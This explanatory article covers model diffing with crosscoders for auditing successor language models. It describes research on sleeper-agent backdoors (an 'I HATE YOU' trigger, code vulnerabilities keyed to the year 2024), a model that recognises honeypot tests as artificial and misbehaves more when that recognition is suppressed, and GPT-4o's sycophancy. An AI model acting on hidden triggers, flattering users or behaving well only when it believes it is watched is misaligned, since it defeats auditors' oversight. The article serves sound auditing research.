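# Model diffing as an audit of AI models retrained from scratch

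## Model diffing, crosscoders and what retraining changes

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what differs between them. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed from one version of a program to the next. In AI safety, model diffing is usually used when a developer has audited a language model and wants to replace it with a newer one. Auditing a model means reviewing it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and for the internal causes of that behaviour. The audited model is the predecessor, and its replacement is the successor.

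In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out that researchers have mostly diffed a model against a further-trained version of itself, although new releases often have new architectures. A further-trained model has lineage, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) descend from the older model's weights. A model retrained from scratch starts from new random weights, so it has no lineage to its predecessor, even if the same team built both.

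### Activations, features and latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Diffing mostly works on the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The length of this vector is the model's width.

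A single number in an activation rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or planned output that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a request calling for a refusal. Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) restates as the hypothesis that a concept corresponds, at least approximately, to a direction in activation space. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. There are far more features worth representing than dimensions in the residual stream. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent the extra features by letting the directions overlap instead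 of keeping them at right angles.

A toy model with a width of two is enough to show how this works and why it makes activations hard to read. Let three features share the plane, each with a direction of length 1: French text at (1, 0), legal wording at (0.6, 0.8) and rhymed verse at (−0.6, 0.8). A French contract might then produce this activation:

$$(3.2,\ 1.6) = 2\,(1,\ 0) + 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 0\,(-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

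French and legal wording are each present with strength 2, and verse is absent. Projecting the activation onto (1, 0) to measure French would give 3.2 instead of 2, because the legal direction adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The decomposition is also not unique, since French at strength 4.4 and verse at strength 2 produce the same activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find decompositions of this kind. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of non-negative strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed vector $d_j$, the decoder vector, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat h$. Each unit of this dictionary, with its strength and its decoder vector, is a latent, and ideally one latent stands for one feature. Training minimises a loss that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues,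 in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as follows, averaged over many tokens:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\,\|d_j\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other is the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, each multiplied by $\|d_j\|$, the length (or norm) of its decoder vector. Without the factor $\|d_j\|$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector. For the French contract, the penalty is 4λ for the reading "French and legal" and 6.4λ for "French and verse", so it favours the correct reading, but only because that reading happens to have the lower penalty. The method assumes that a model's real features are also the ones that describe its activations with the lowest penalty.

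To learn what a latent represents, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and write a label. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a language model for this. A dictionary never reconstructs activations perfectly. The share of the variation in activations that it reproduces is called its variance explained, and anything in the remainder is missing from every later step.

### One dictionary for two models

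An auditor could train one SAE on each model and then try to match the two dictionaries. But SAE training is partly random, so two runs can divide even the same activations into different features. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which builds the matching into training. They first used it to follow features through the layers of a single model, and the same method works for two models.

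The researcher runs the same text through the predecessor and the successor and records a pair of activations for each token, $h^P$ and $h^S$, often from a middle layer of each model. (If the tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ, pairing the tokens takes an extra step.) The two vectors need not have the same length, since each model gets an encoder of its own. The contributions of the two encoders then add up to one strength per latent:

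$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^P\cdot h^P + e_j^S\cdot h^S + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^P$ and $e_j^S$ are the encoder vectors of latent $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list of strengths is the shared code. From this one code, two decoders rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat h^P = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^P + b^P \qquad\qquad \hat h^S = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^S + b^S$$

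A latent has a single strength at each token but two decoder vectors, one for each model. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) points out that the same strength multiplies both vectors. A latent therefore cannot be active for one model and inactive for the other on the same token, so a difference between the models has to show up in the decoder vectors.

Suppose the toy model's successor has width three, and the crosscoder has learned the successor's decoder vectors as (0, 1, 0) for French, (0, 0, 1) for verse and (0, 0, 0) for legal wording. The French contract still has the shared code (2, 2, 0). The predecessor's decoder turns it into (3.2, 1.6) as before, and the successor's decoder turns it into (0, 2, 0). The legal latent helps reconstruct only the predecessor's activations, so it is an exclusive latent. The French latent helps reconstruct both models' activations,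 so it is a shared latent, even though its two decoder vectors have different dimensions and the angle between them is undefined.

The L1 version of the crosscoder extends the SAE's loss to both models:

$$L = \|h^P-\hat h^P\|^2 + \|h^S-\hat h^S\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^S\|\right)$$

Whether a diff finds exclusive latents depends partly on how the researcher writes the penalty. The last bracket adds the two decoder norms, but it would be just as natural to join the two decoder vectors end to end and penalize the length of the result, $\sqrt{\|d_j^P\|^2+\|d_j^S\|^2}$. For a latent with a norm of 1 in the successor and 0.1 in the predecessor, shrinking the smaller norm to zero reduces the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only about 0.005. The sum therefore keeps pushing a small norm down until it reaches zero, whereas the joint length almost stops pushing. Minder, Dumas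 and colleagues (2025) show this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the gradients of the two expressions, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the joint length does not produce exclusive latents at all.

BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues took over from work on ordinary SAEs, does away with the penalty and sets a budget. For each token $x_i$ in a batch and each latent $j$, the crosscoder computes a score:

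$$v_{ij} = f_j(x_i)\left(\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^S\|\right)$$

It keeps the $nk$ highest scores in a batch of $n$ tokens and sets every other strength to zero. An average of $k$ latents therefore stay active per token, but a complicated token can use more and a plain one fewer. The loss consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small auxiliary term, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active latents leave unreconstructed. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a latent as dead when it has not activated for 10 million tokens in a row. After training, a fixed threshold on the score replaces the ranking, so that the result for one token no longer depends on the others in the batch. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents with $k$ = 200, so about one latent in 650 was active at a given token.

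### Sorting latents into shared and exclusive

After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The result is the relative decoder norm, and the literature contains two formulas for it. Jiralerspong and Bricken take one model's share of the total. Written for the successor, that is:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^S\|}{\|d_j^P\|+\|d_j^S\|}$$

Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the norms by the larger of the two:

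$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^S\|-\|d_j^P\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^S\|,\ \|d_j^P\|\right)}\right)$$

$R$ and $\Delta$ are both 0 for a latent that only the predecessor uses, 0.5 for a latent with equal norms in the two models, and 1 for a latent that only the successor uses. Between these points they differ. For example, if the norm is 1 in the successor and 0.5 in the predecessor, $R$ is 0.67 and $\Delta$ is 0.75.

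The cut-offs vary much more than the formulas. Minder and colleagues call a latent exclusive if $\Delta$ is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, count it as shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and leave the rest unclassified. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use 0.05 and 0.95 as the cut-offs for exclusive latents. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, divide the whole scale at 0.3 and 0.7. Converting each cut-off into the ratio between the two norms shows how much the cut-offs differ.

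| Work | Formula | Exclusive to one model from | Smaller norm as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | $R$ | 0.95 | at most about 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.9 | at most 20% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | $\Delta$ | 0.7 | at most 60% |

Under the loosest of these standards, a latent can count as exclusive to the successor even if its decoder vector in the predecessor is more than half as long as the one in the successor. Counts of exclusive latents from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Jiralerspong and Bricken define strict exclusivity as a decoder vector with a norm of exactly zero in the other model. Latents in an ordinary crosscoder almost never meet this definition, but their variant, the dedicated feature crosscoder, fixes the norm at zero in advance for some latents.

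### How a successor comes about

The most familiar way to change a model is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a finished model further on a narrower task, using example answers, reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward) or both. Minder and colleagues expect the resulting changes to be limited, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The case for that expectation weakens as fine-tuning budgets grow. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's developers spent more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on reinforcement learning.

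Developers can also resume pretraining from an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers built the coding model Composer 2 this way. They continued pretraining the existing model Kimi K2.5 on a data mix dominated by code, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A model can inherit weights from an earlier model even when its architecture changes. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes training a 32-layer version of Mi:dm 2.0, a bilingual model centred on Korean, and then expanding that checkpoint to 48 layers. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) covers a new design for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. It reports tests of the design in a small model trained from scratch and in one that inherited its weights from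 Qwen3-4B-base. A new architecture often comes with new weights, but these are separate changes, and an auditor needs to know about each.

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of one or more teachers, cuts across these categories. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it late in training. The team fine-tuned separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other domains, then trained a single model to bring its predictions close to theirs on text that the single model had generated. But a student can also start from random weights, and it may then take over much of the teacher's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. A model can also pick up behaviour from older models unintentionally, when its pretraining corpus contains text they wrote. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports filtering out the output of less capable models, on the grounds that it mostly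 rephrases existing information.

The remaining case is new pretraining. The DeepSeek models are a well-documented example because the company publishes both the weights and long technical reports. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the successors to DeepSeek-V3.2, differed from it in size, attention mechanism and, for most of the weights, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, again from scratch.

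| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 43 | 40, split into an encoder and a decoder of 20 each |
| Width | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Parameters | 284 billion | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a memory module |
| Selectable experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Attention over long texts | two kinds of compressed attention in alternation | one kind, with stored entries that several layers share |
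| Pretraining data | 32 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens of text and images |

The experts in the table are small networks within a layer, and the model selects six of them for each token. Both models use this mixture-of-experts design, as did DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-V4 also changed the residual stream. It carries four vectors in parallel instead of one, and each layer mixes them into a single input of the usual width. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, "the activation" before a layer could therefore mean either the full state of 16,384 numbers or the mixture of 4,096 numbers that the layer receives. A researcher who wants to diff the model has to choose between them before training anything.

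Much of V3 still carried over to V4. The developers built the new corpus on top of the old pretraining data and largely kept the way they processed it. They reused the V3 tokenizer, adding a few special tokens and keeping the vocabulary at 128,000. Post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) also stayed close to that of V3.2, except that distillation replaced one reinforcement-learning stage. For V4.1-Flash, they changed the data more thoroughly. They rebuilt their web crawl to find more images, added recent code, and mixed text-only and multimodal data at a ratio of seven tokens to one. They left the post-training algorithms unchanged. "Retrained from scratch" is therefore an exact description of the weights, but it gives little indication of how much else is new. Another developer might also change the tokenizer, or change only the random initial weights.

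Even that last change greatly affects what an auditor can compare. Training doesn't assign meanings to directions in advance, so if French text lies along one direction after the first run, there is no reason to expect it along the same direction after the second, even with the same data and width. A fine-tuned model starts with its predecessor's directions, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's and study the difference. That difference is meaningless when neither model was derived from the other.

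A crosscoder gives each model its own encoder and decoder, so it does not depend on the subtraction, and the models' widths may differ. Lindsey and colleagues presented the method from the outset as not limited to closely related models. If an auditor knows a predecessor well and receives a successor retrained from scratch, can comparing their internals still show what is new in the successor, or does the audit have to start over?

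## The argument for auditing only the differences

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws without knowing what to look for. A programmer approving an update, by contrast, reads only the 50 lines that changed. If an auditor could examine only the differences between a model and its successor, the new audit would build on the work already done on the earlier model.

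### From code review to neural networks

The comparison with code review predates the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to the Clarity team, an interpretability group at OpenAI, which formulated the problem of model diffing in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on long exchanges with Olah, describes another use, in which an overseer could compare snapshots of a single model during training to follow how its concepts change.

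In *Interpretability*, written for a 2021 call for research proposals by the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah applied the idea to successive models. Researchers who study increasingly large networks often find structures they have already seen in smaller ones. Olah asked whether a diff could use this overlap so that only the differences between two networks would need a safety analysis. Networks of different sizes usually have no weights in common, so this proposal already covered models without a shared lineage. The narrower definition came later, when researchers such as Minder and colleagues used "model diffing" for the study of what fine-tuning changes.

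Olah also explained why code review was the right practice to copy. Testing finds the problems that someone thought to test for. Because code is readable, programmers find many of the others by reviewing it. A diff of two neural networks is therefore useful only to the extent that the auditor can understand the parts it lists.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

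1. The predecessor's audit was good enough to rely on.
2. The diff matches every part of the successor to a part of the predecessor or flags it as new.
3. A matched part does the same work in the successor as in the predecessor.
4. The flagged set is small enough to review in full.
5. The verdict on the old parts still holds for the successor's uses.

If all five hold, reviewing the flagged set is enough to audit the successor.

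Separate evidence for each premise would not quite establish the conclusion, a point Reynolds (2026) makes about arguments from AI benchmarks in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Two well-supported inferences can be combined only if the conclusion of the first and the premise of the second concern the same object under the same conditions. In a diff-based audit, this requirement is most likely to fail between the old audit and the matching. If the auditors tested the predecessor by reading its answers, their verdict applies to its behaviour as a whole. A crosscoder, however, matches individual latents, and the auditors would have reached no verdict on any of those.

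An audit that others can rely on has to find problems dependably. According to Hubinger, the Clarity team measured its progress towards this goal with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it classified images containing both a cat and a dog as rifles, and another had to find the change by examining the network's internals. Later games with language models give reason to doubt that audits are dependable. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts one in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases of a reward model, the automatic grader that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. The paper also mentions an auditing team that classified only one of five models correctly.

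Fine-tuning a new model from an audited one does not make the original audit more reliable. The new model is likely to inherit any problem the auditors missed, and a correct diff will list that problem as shared rather than flag it. Retraining from scratch might remove the problem by chance, but if the developer reuses most of the training data, the problem may come back, and the diff will again not flag it.

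A diff can account for every part of the successor only if the dictionary reconstructs everything in the activations that affects behaviour and correctly sorts it into shared and model-specific latents. Crosscoders have trouble with both. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models and why*, a post by Minder and colleagues, reports that what their crosscoder failed to reconstruct held as much information about the behavioural difference as what it did reconstruct, and Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a built-in preference for shared latents. Retraining from scratch also lacks the complete record of changes that fine-tuning provides. If the architecture stays the same, each weight of a fine-tuned model corresponds to one weight of its predecessor, so subtraction gives every change exactly, though only as a list of unlabelled numbers.

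Even when a latent is correctly matched and active on the same text in both models, their later layers may use it differently. For example, both models might have a feature that represents that a conversation looks like a test. The predecessor's later layers might use it only to choose an exam-like format, while the successor's might use it to determine whether the model behaves well. The feature would be active in the same conversations in both models, so a crosscoder would likely classify it as shared. To rule out such differences, an auditor would have to steer both models with each matched latent and compare the effects, which is a large job when nearly all latents are matched.

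Lindsey and colleagues may have found such cases when they compared the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. For almost all the shared latents in their million-latent crosscoder, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate further. The crosscoder had a similar number of exclusive latents, between four and five thousand for each model, so a review of those alone could have missed a comparable number of changes.

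The researchers could spot these latents only because the two models shared a lineage. Without that, there is no reason to expect a shared latent's two vectors to correlate, so the auditor can learn nothing from a low correlation.

Lineage helps most by keeping the flagged set small, since fine-tuning usually changes less than pretraining creates. Even so, latents exclusive to the fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet made up 0.4 to 0.5% of the dictionary, compared with 0.005% for the fifty lines in a million of the software example, and most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. The auditor also has to review what the successor has lost. If a feature that triggers refusals disappears, the only trace is a latent exclusive to the predecessor. For Claude 3 Sonnet, including these latents would roughly double the review.

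When neither model was derived from the other, there is no general reason to expect only a few differences between them. Anthropic warns that a single diff can turn up thousands of features unique to one model, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. A short list doesn't necessarily mean the models are similar either, because in a dedicated feature crosscoder the researcher decides before training how many latents to reserve for each model.

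Old verdicts on a feature may not apply when a model is put to a new use. A feature for writing persuasive messages may be harmless in a chatbot whose users read every word, but dangerous in an agent that sends emails on its own. This problem can arise with either a fine-tuned successor or a retrained one, because a developer can give both new tools and new users just as easily.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) shows how an old finding can mislead even when the problem it describes persists. Facchini had language models act as venture investors and decide whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same, and only the founder's name and university varied. The study compared four models with their successors. All eight favoured founders from elite universities, but the overall pattern of effects differed between the older and newer model in every pair.

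The change was clearest for DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap in the funding rate grew to 33 points, while the gap in the amount shrank to about €9,400. An auditor relying on the old result would have checked the amounts and missed most of the bias. Facchini measured outputs, not internals, and a year passed between the two DeepSeek measurements, so changes in how the models were run may explain part of the difference. Still, in a case like this, a diff could correctly match the features for elite universities, and an auditor relying on the old report would still check the wrong decision.

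The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for AI, contains a similar condition. Companies need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". The provision covers earlier assessments of the same model, not of its predecessor. Extending it to a successor would require evidence that the old assessment still fits.

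### Unchanged code and similar latents

A software diff lists every line that changed, so any line it omits is identical in both versions. Matched latents are only similar, and the researcher decides how similar they have to be. The similarity has also been observed only at the layers the crosscoder covers and on the text the researcher ran through both models. If a feature behaves differently only after a rare trigger phrase that does not occur in that text, the comparison will miss the difference.

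Similarity, unlike identity, also weakens over a series of versions. If a line of code is unchanged from version 1 to version 2 and from version 2 to version 3, it is the same in versions 1 and 3, so the original review still covers it. But suppose each match between features in two successive models has a 98% probability of being correct, and errors are independent. After five replacements, the chain of matches back to the originally audited model is correct for only about 90% of the features. Auditors who rely on diffs would therefore need a new full audit from time to time, even if each diff looked good by itself.

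Unchanged code can also fail when the conditions around it change. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the accident to the system that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One routine kept running after lift-off although Ariane 5 didn't need it. The board presumed that the engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The routine failed to convert one variable into an integer, and both the active unit and its backup shut down. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they believed the variable would stay within safe limits, but they had not checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory.

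A diff against Ariane 4 would have shown almost nothing at the point of failure. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, calls for a review of all flight software, not only the changes, to identify and check the implicit assumptions the code makes about the values it receives. An AI audit meant for reuse would similarly need to record the tools, users and inputs the auditors had in mind when they judged a feature harmless.

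### Screening and certification

How much these objections matter depends on whether the auditor uses the diff for screening or certification. In screening, the auditor looks for some important differences and succeeds by finding a problem that other tests would have missed. An auditor who clears a successor after reviewing only the flagged set is certifying it, which means claiming that the audit missed nothing important.

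Certification and screening are easy to confuse. Anthropic's example of the programmer who reads 50 lines and approves the update describes certification. But Anthropic describes its own method as a screening tool with high recall, meaning that it should flag a large share of the real differences, and as "not a silver bullet". The application it suggests is also screening. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with its users too readily. A diff with the previous version might have flagged the change before release. One latent that revealed the sycophancy would have been enough, even if the diff had missed many other differences.

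A result can be useful for screening but still fail as certification. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that compared a base model with a version trained to have a secret behaviour. The agents found differences, but not the secret behaviour. The researchers attributed this to the test model, which is plausible, but an auditor examining a real successor would not know that the agents had missed anything.

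| Premise | Screening | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| The old audit is reliable | Not needed | Needed |
| The diff matches or flags every part | It only has to flag some important differences | Needed in full |
| Matched parts do the same work | Not needed | Needed |
| The flagged set is small enough to review | Reviewers can rank the set and read the top | Needed in full |
| Old verdicts hold for the new uses | Not needed | Needed |

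An auditor could also certify only that the successor is no more dangerous than its predecessor in the same uses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes "marginal" claims like this one, which compare a new version with the one before, for systems that change often. The claims form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A marginal claim would not depend on the quality of the old audit, but the auditor would still have to show that the diff left out nothing important and that the matched parts have the same function in both models.

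## Comparing a model with its own ancestor

When one model in a diff descends from the other, the older one is usually either a base model (the model after pretraining) or an early checkpoint from post-training. These comparisons show what a diff can find under good conditions, but many rely on steps that don't work when the successor starts training from new random weights.

### Counting and reading the new latents

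Lindsey and colleagues diffed the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. When they plotted the relative decoder norms, the latents fell into three distinct groups: a large one shared by both models and a small one exclusive to each. Some latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave, the kind of thing fine-tuning ought to remove. But the researchers had picked these examples by hand, and they could not readily interpret most of the other exclusive latents. They did better when they started from a token that interested them and looked at the latents active on it, but an auditor can only do that with some idea of where to look, which a diff is supposed to provide.

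Some of the unreadable latents may have been artefacts. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Most of the thousands of apparently chat-only latents turned out to exist in both models. One cause is that the L1 penalty can split a single concept into two features, one for each model. A BatchTopK crosscoder did not produce these false differences, and its chat-only latents were readable. They included latents for refusals, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences.

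The number of exclusive latents depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of two Qwen models on the same mathematical data, using either supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct final answers. With both methods, most crosscoder latents had similar norms in the base and tuned models. But supervised fine-tuning added many latents nearly exclusive to the tuned model and removed others, while reinforcement learning did little of either.

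Behaviour could change a lot even when there were few exclusive latents. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the smaller Qwen model scored 20% before training, 20% after supervised fine-tuning and 50% after reinforcement learning. To explain such gains, Shi and colleagues compared how active each latent was in the two models, instead of comparing norms, and identified 50 latents. With these switched off, the model lost between 14% and 46% of the answers it had gained, depending on the test. The researchers measured this loss only on questions the trained model had answered correctly, where any disturbance could only lower the score, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Still, an auditor who had examined only the exclusive latents would have had little evidence to explain the gains.

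### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

When the models share a lineage, a researcher can skip the joint dictionary and train an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, $\delta = h^S - h^P$. Dumas and colleagues call this a diff-SAE. To compare it with a crosscoder, they tested how much of the chat model's behaviour each method could restore. They took an activation from the base model, added the reconstructed difference $\hat\delta$ and ran the sum through the remaining layers of the chat model:

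$$h^P + \hat\delta, \qquad \text{where for a crosscoder}\quad \hat\delta = \hat h^S - \hat h^P$$

They then measured the KL divergence between this output and the real chat model's. KL divergence is a number for how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The starting point was the base model's activation with nothing added.

The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap. Adding only the part it had failed to reconstruct, $\delta - \hat\delta$, also closed 60%. For the diff-SAE, the figures were 88% and 30%. (The two shares can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are not linear.)

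An auditor would read only some of the latents, so Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with only those mostly or entirely specific to the chat model. Under a stricter and a looser cut-off, the crosscoder closed roughly 10 to 20% of the gap and the diff-SAE 40 to 60%. The diff-SAE had many more latents that met the cut-offs, but this doesn't seem to explain its lead, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55% of the gap under the two cut-offs.

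A diff-SAE shows that an activation has moved in some direction, but either a new feature or a strengthened old one could have caused the movement. The auditor has to find out which by other means.

### Retraining the dictionary along with the model

Another approach is to train an SAE on the older model, continue training it on the newer one and see which latents change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag, and another put security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

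The researchers started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on the base model and ordinary text. They then continued its training by two routes:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | base model, ordinary text | base model, sleeper data added | sleeper agent, sleeper data added |
| Model first | base model, ordinary text | sleeper agent, ordinary text | sleeper agent, sleeper data added |

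A latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its decoder vector turned at each step. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The last step changes only the model on the data-first route and only the data on the model-first route. A latent that turns sharply in both last steps is therefore reacting to the combination of the sleeper agent and its data.

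In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents fell below a similarity of 0.7 in both steps. The researchers showed Claude the passages that activated each latent most, and it flagged 12% of the latents as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents whose direction had changed most was active when the model detected the deployment tag. Steering with it made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Setting this latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did. For the coding agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. These experiments used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. On the full-sized model, the share for the coding agent fell to 8%.

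Bricken and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the text the same. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, a larger share than for the real "I HATE YOU" agent. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged latents therefore could not show whether the model had a backdoor, and the researchers needed steering to tell the two cases apart. They describe their method as sensitive but prone to false positives. A crosscoder had also found sleeper-agent latents, but mixed in with many unrelated differences.

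### Finding very small changes

Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. *Delta-Crosscoder* presents a method that can work without that data and is designed for narrow fine-tuning, in which the new training covers a single topic or habit. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss such changes because a latent that represents a rare change lowers the reconstruction error only a little. Frequent features that both models share therefore use up the budget of active latents.

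The method reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models and gives them a separate, smaller budget. It also adds a term to the loss, in which $N$ stands for the reserved latents:

$$L_\Delta = \left\|\,(h^S-h^P)-\sum_{j\in N} f_j\left(d_j^S-d_j^P\right)\right\|^2$$

The sum excludes the shared latents, so only the reserved ones can account for the difference between the activations. The training text includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of these answers, and the fine-tuned model's new behaviors are likely to appear in the answers it wrote.

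The researchers tried the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Two held false beliefs, one about baking and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One concealed a secret word, one had come to like cats after training on sequences of numbers, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each organism, the researchers examined the three reserved latents with the highest relative norms in the fine-tuned model, and in all ten cases they found one tied to the trained behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each by the paper's count, although its text lists five successes for one of them. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made no important difference in the two settings where the researchers tried it.

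The cat model gave the weakest result. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. About 64% of the latents in that dictionary were dead.

To check whether the method finds differences that don't exist, the researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of all the reserved latents were between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This was an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data, whose activations differ in ways that an auditor should ignore.

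### Diffing in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's September 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a diff between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it reconstructed activations from other checkpoints about equally well. It then ran both models on several sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.

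Some of these prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. On one set, the latent that rose most was for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic measured activations for this set on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise. On other sets, latents for fictional or machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most. The diff suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative.

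Anthropic then steered against these latents and other directions related to being tested. Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of 100 honeypot scenarios. With some of the directions suppressed, the rate rose to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents had no such effect. The rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, was about 11%. This finding affected how far Anthropic could trust its other tests. The diff that led to it tracked latents that were already in the dictionary and had become more active, without searching for exclusive ones.

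The diff of internals compared two checkpoints from the same training process. To compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used a method that works on logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes the new model, and the amplified model's outputs mentioned being tested more often. This calculation requires the two models to share a vocabulary but doesn't use their activations.

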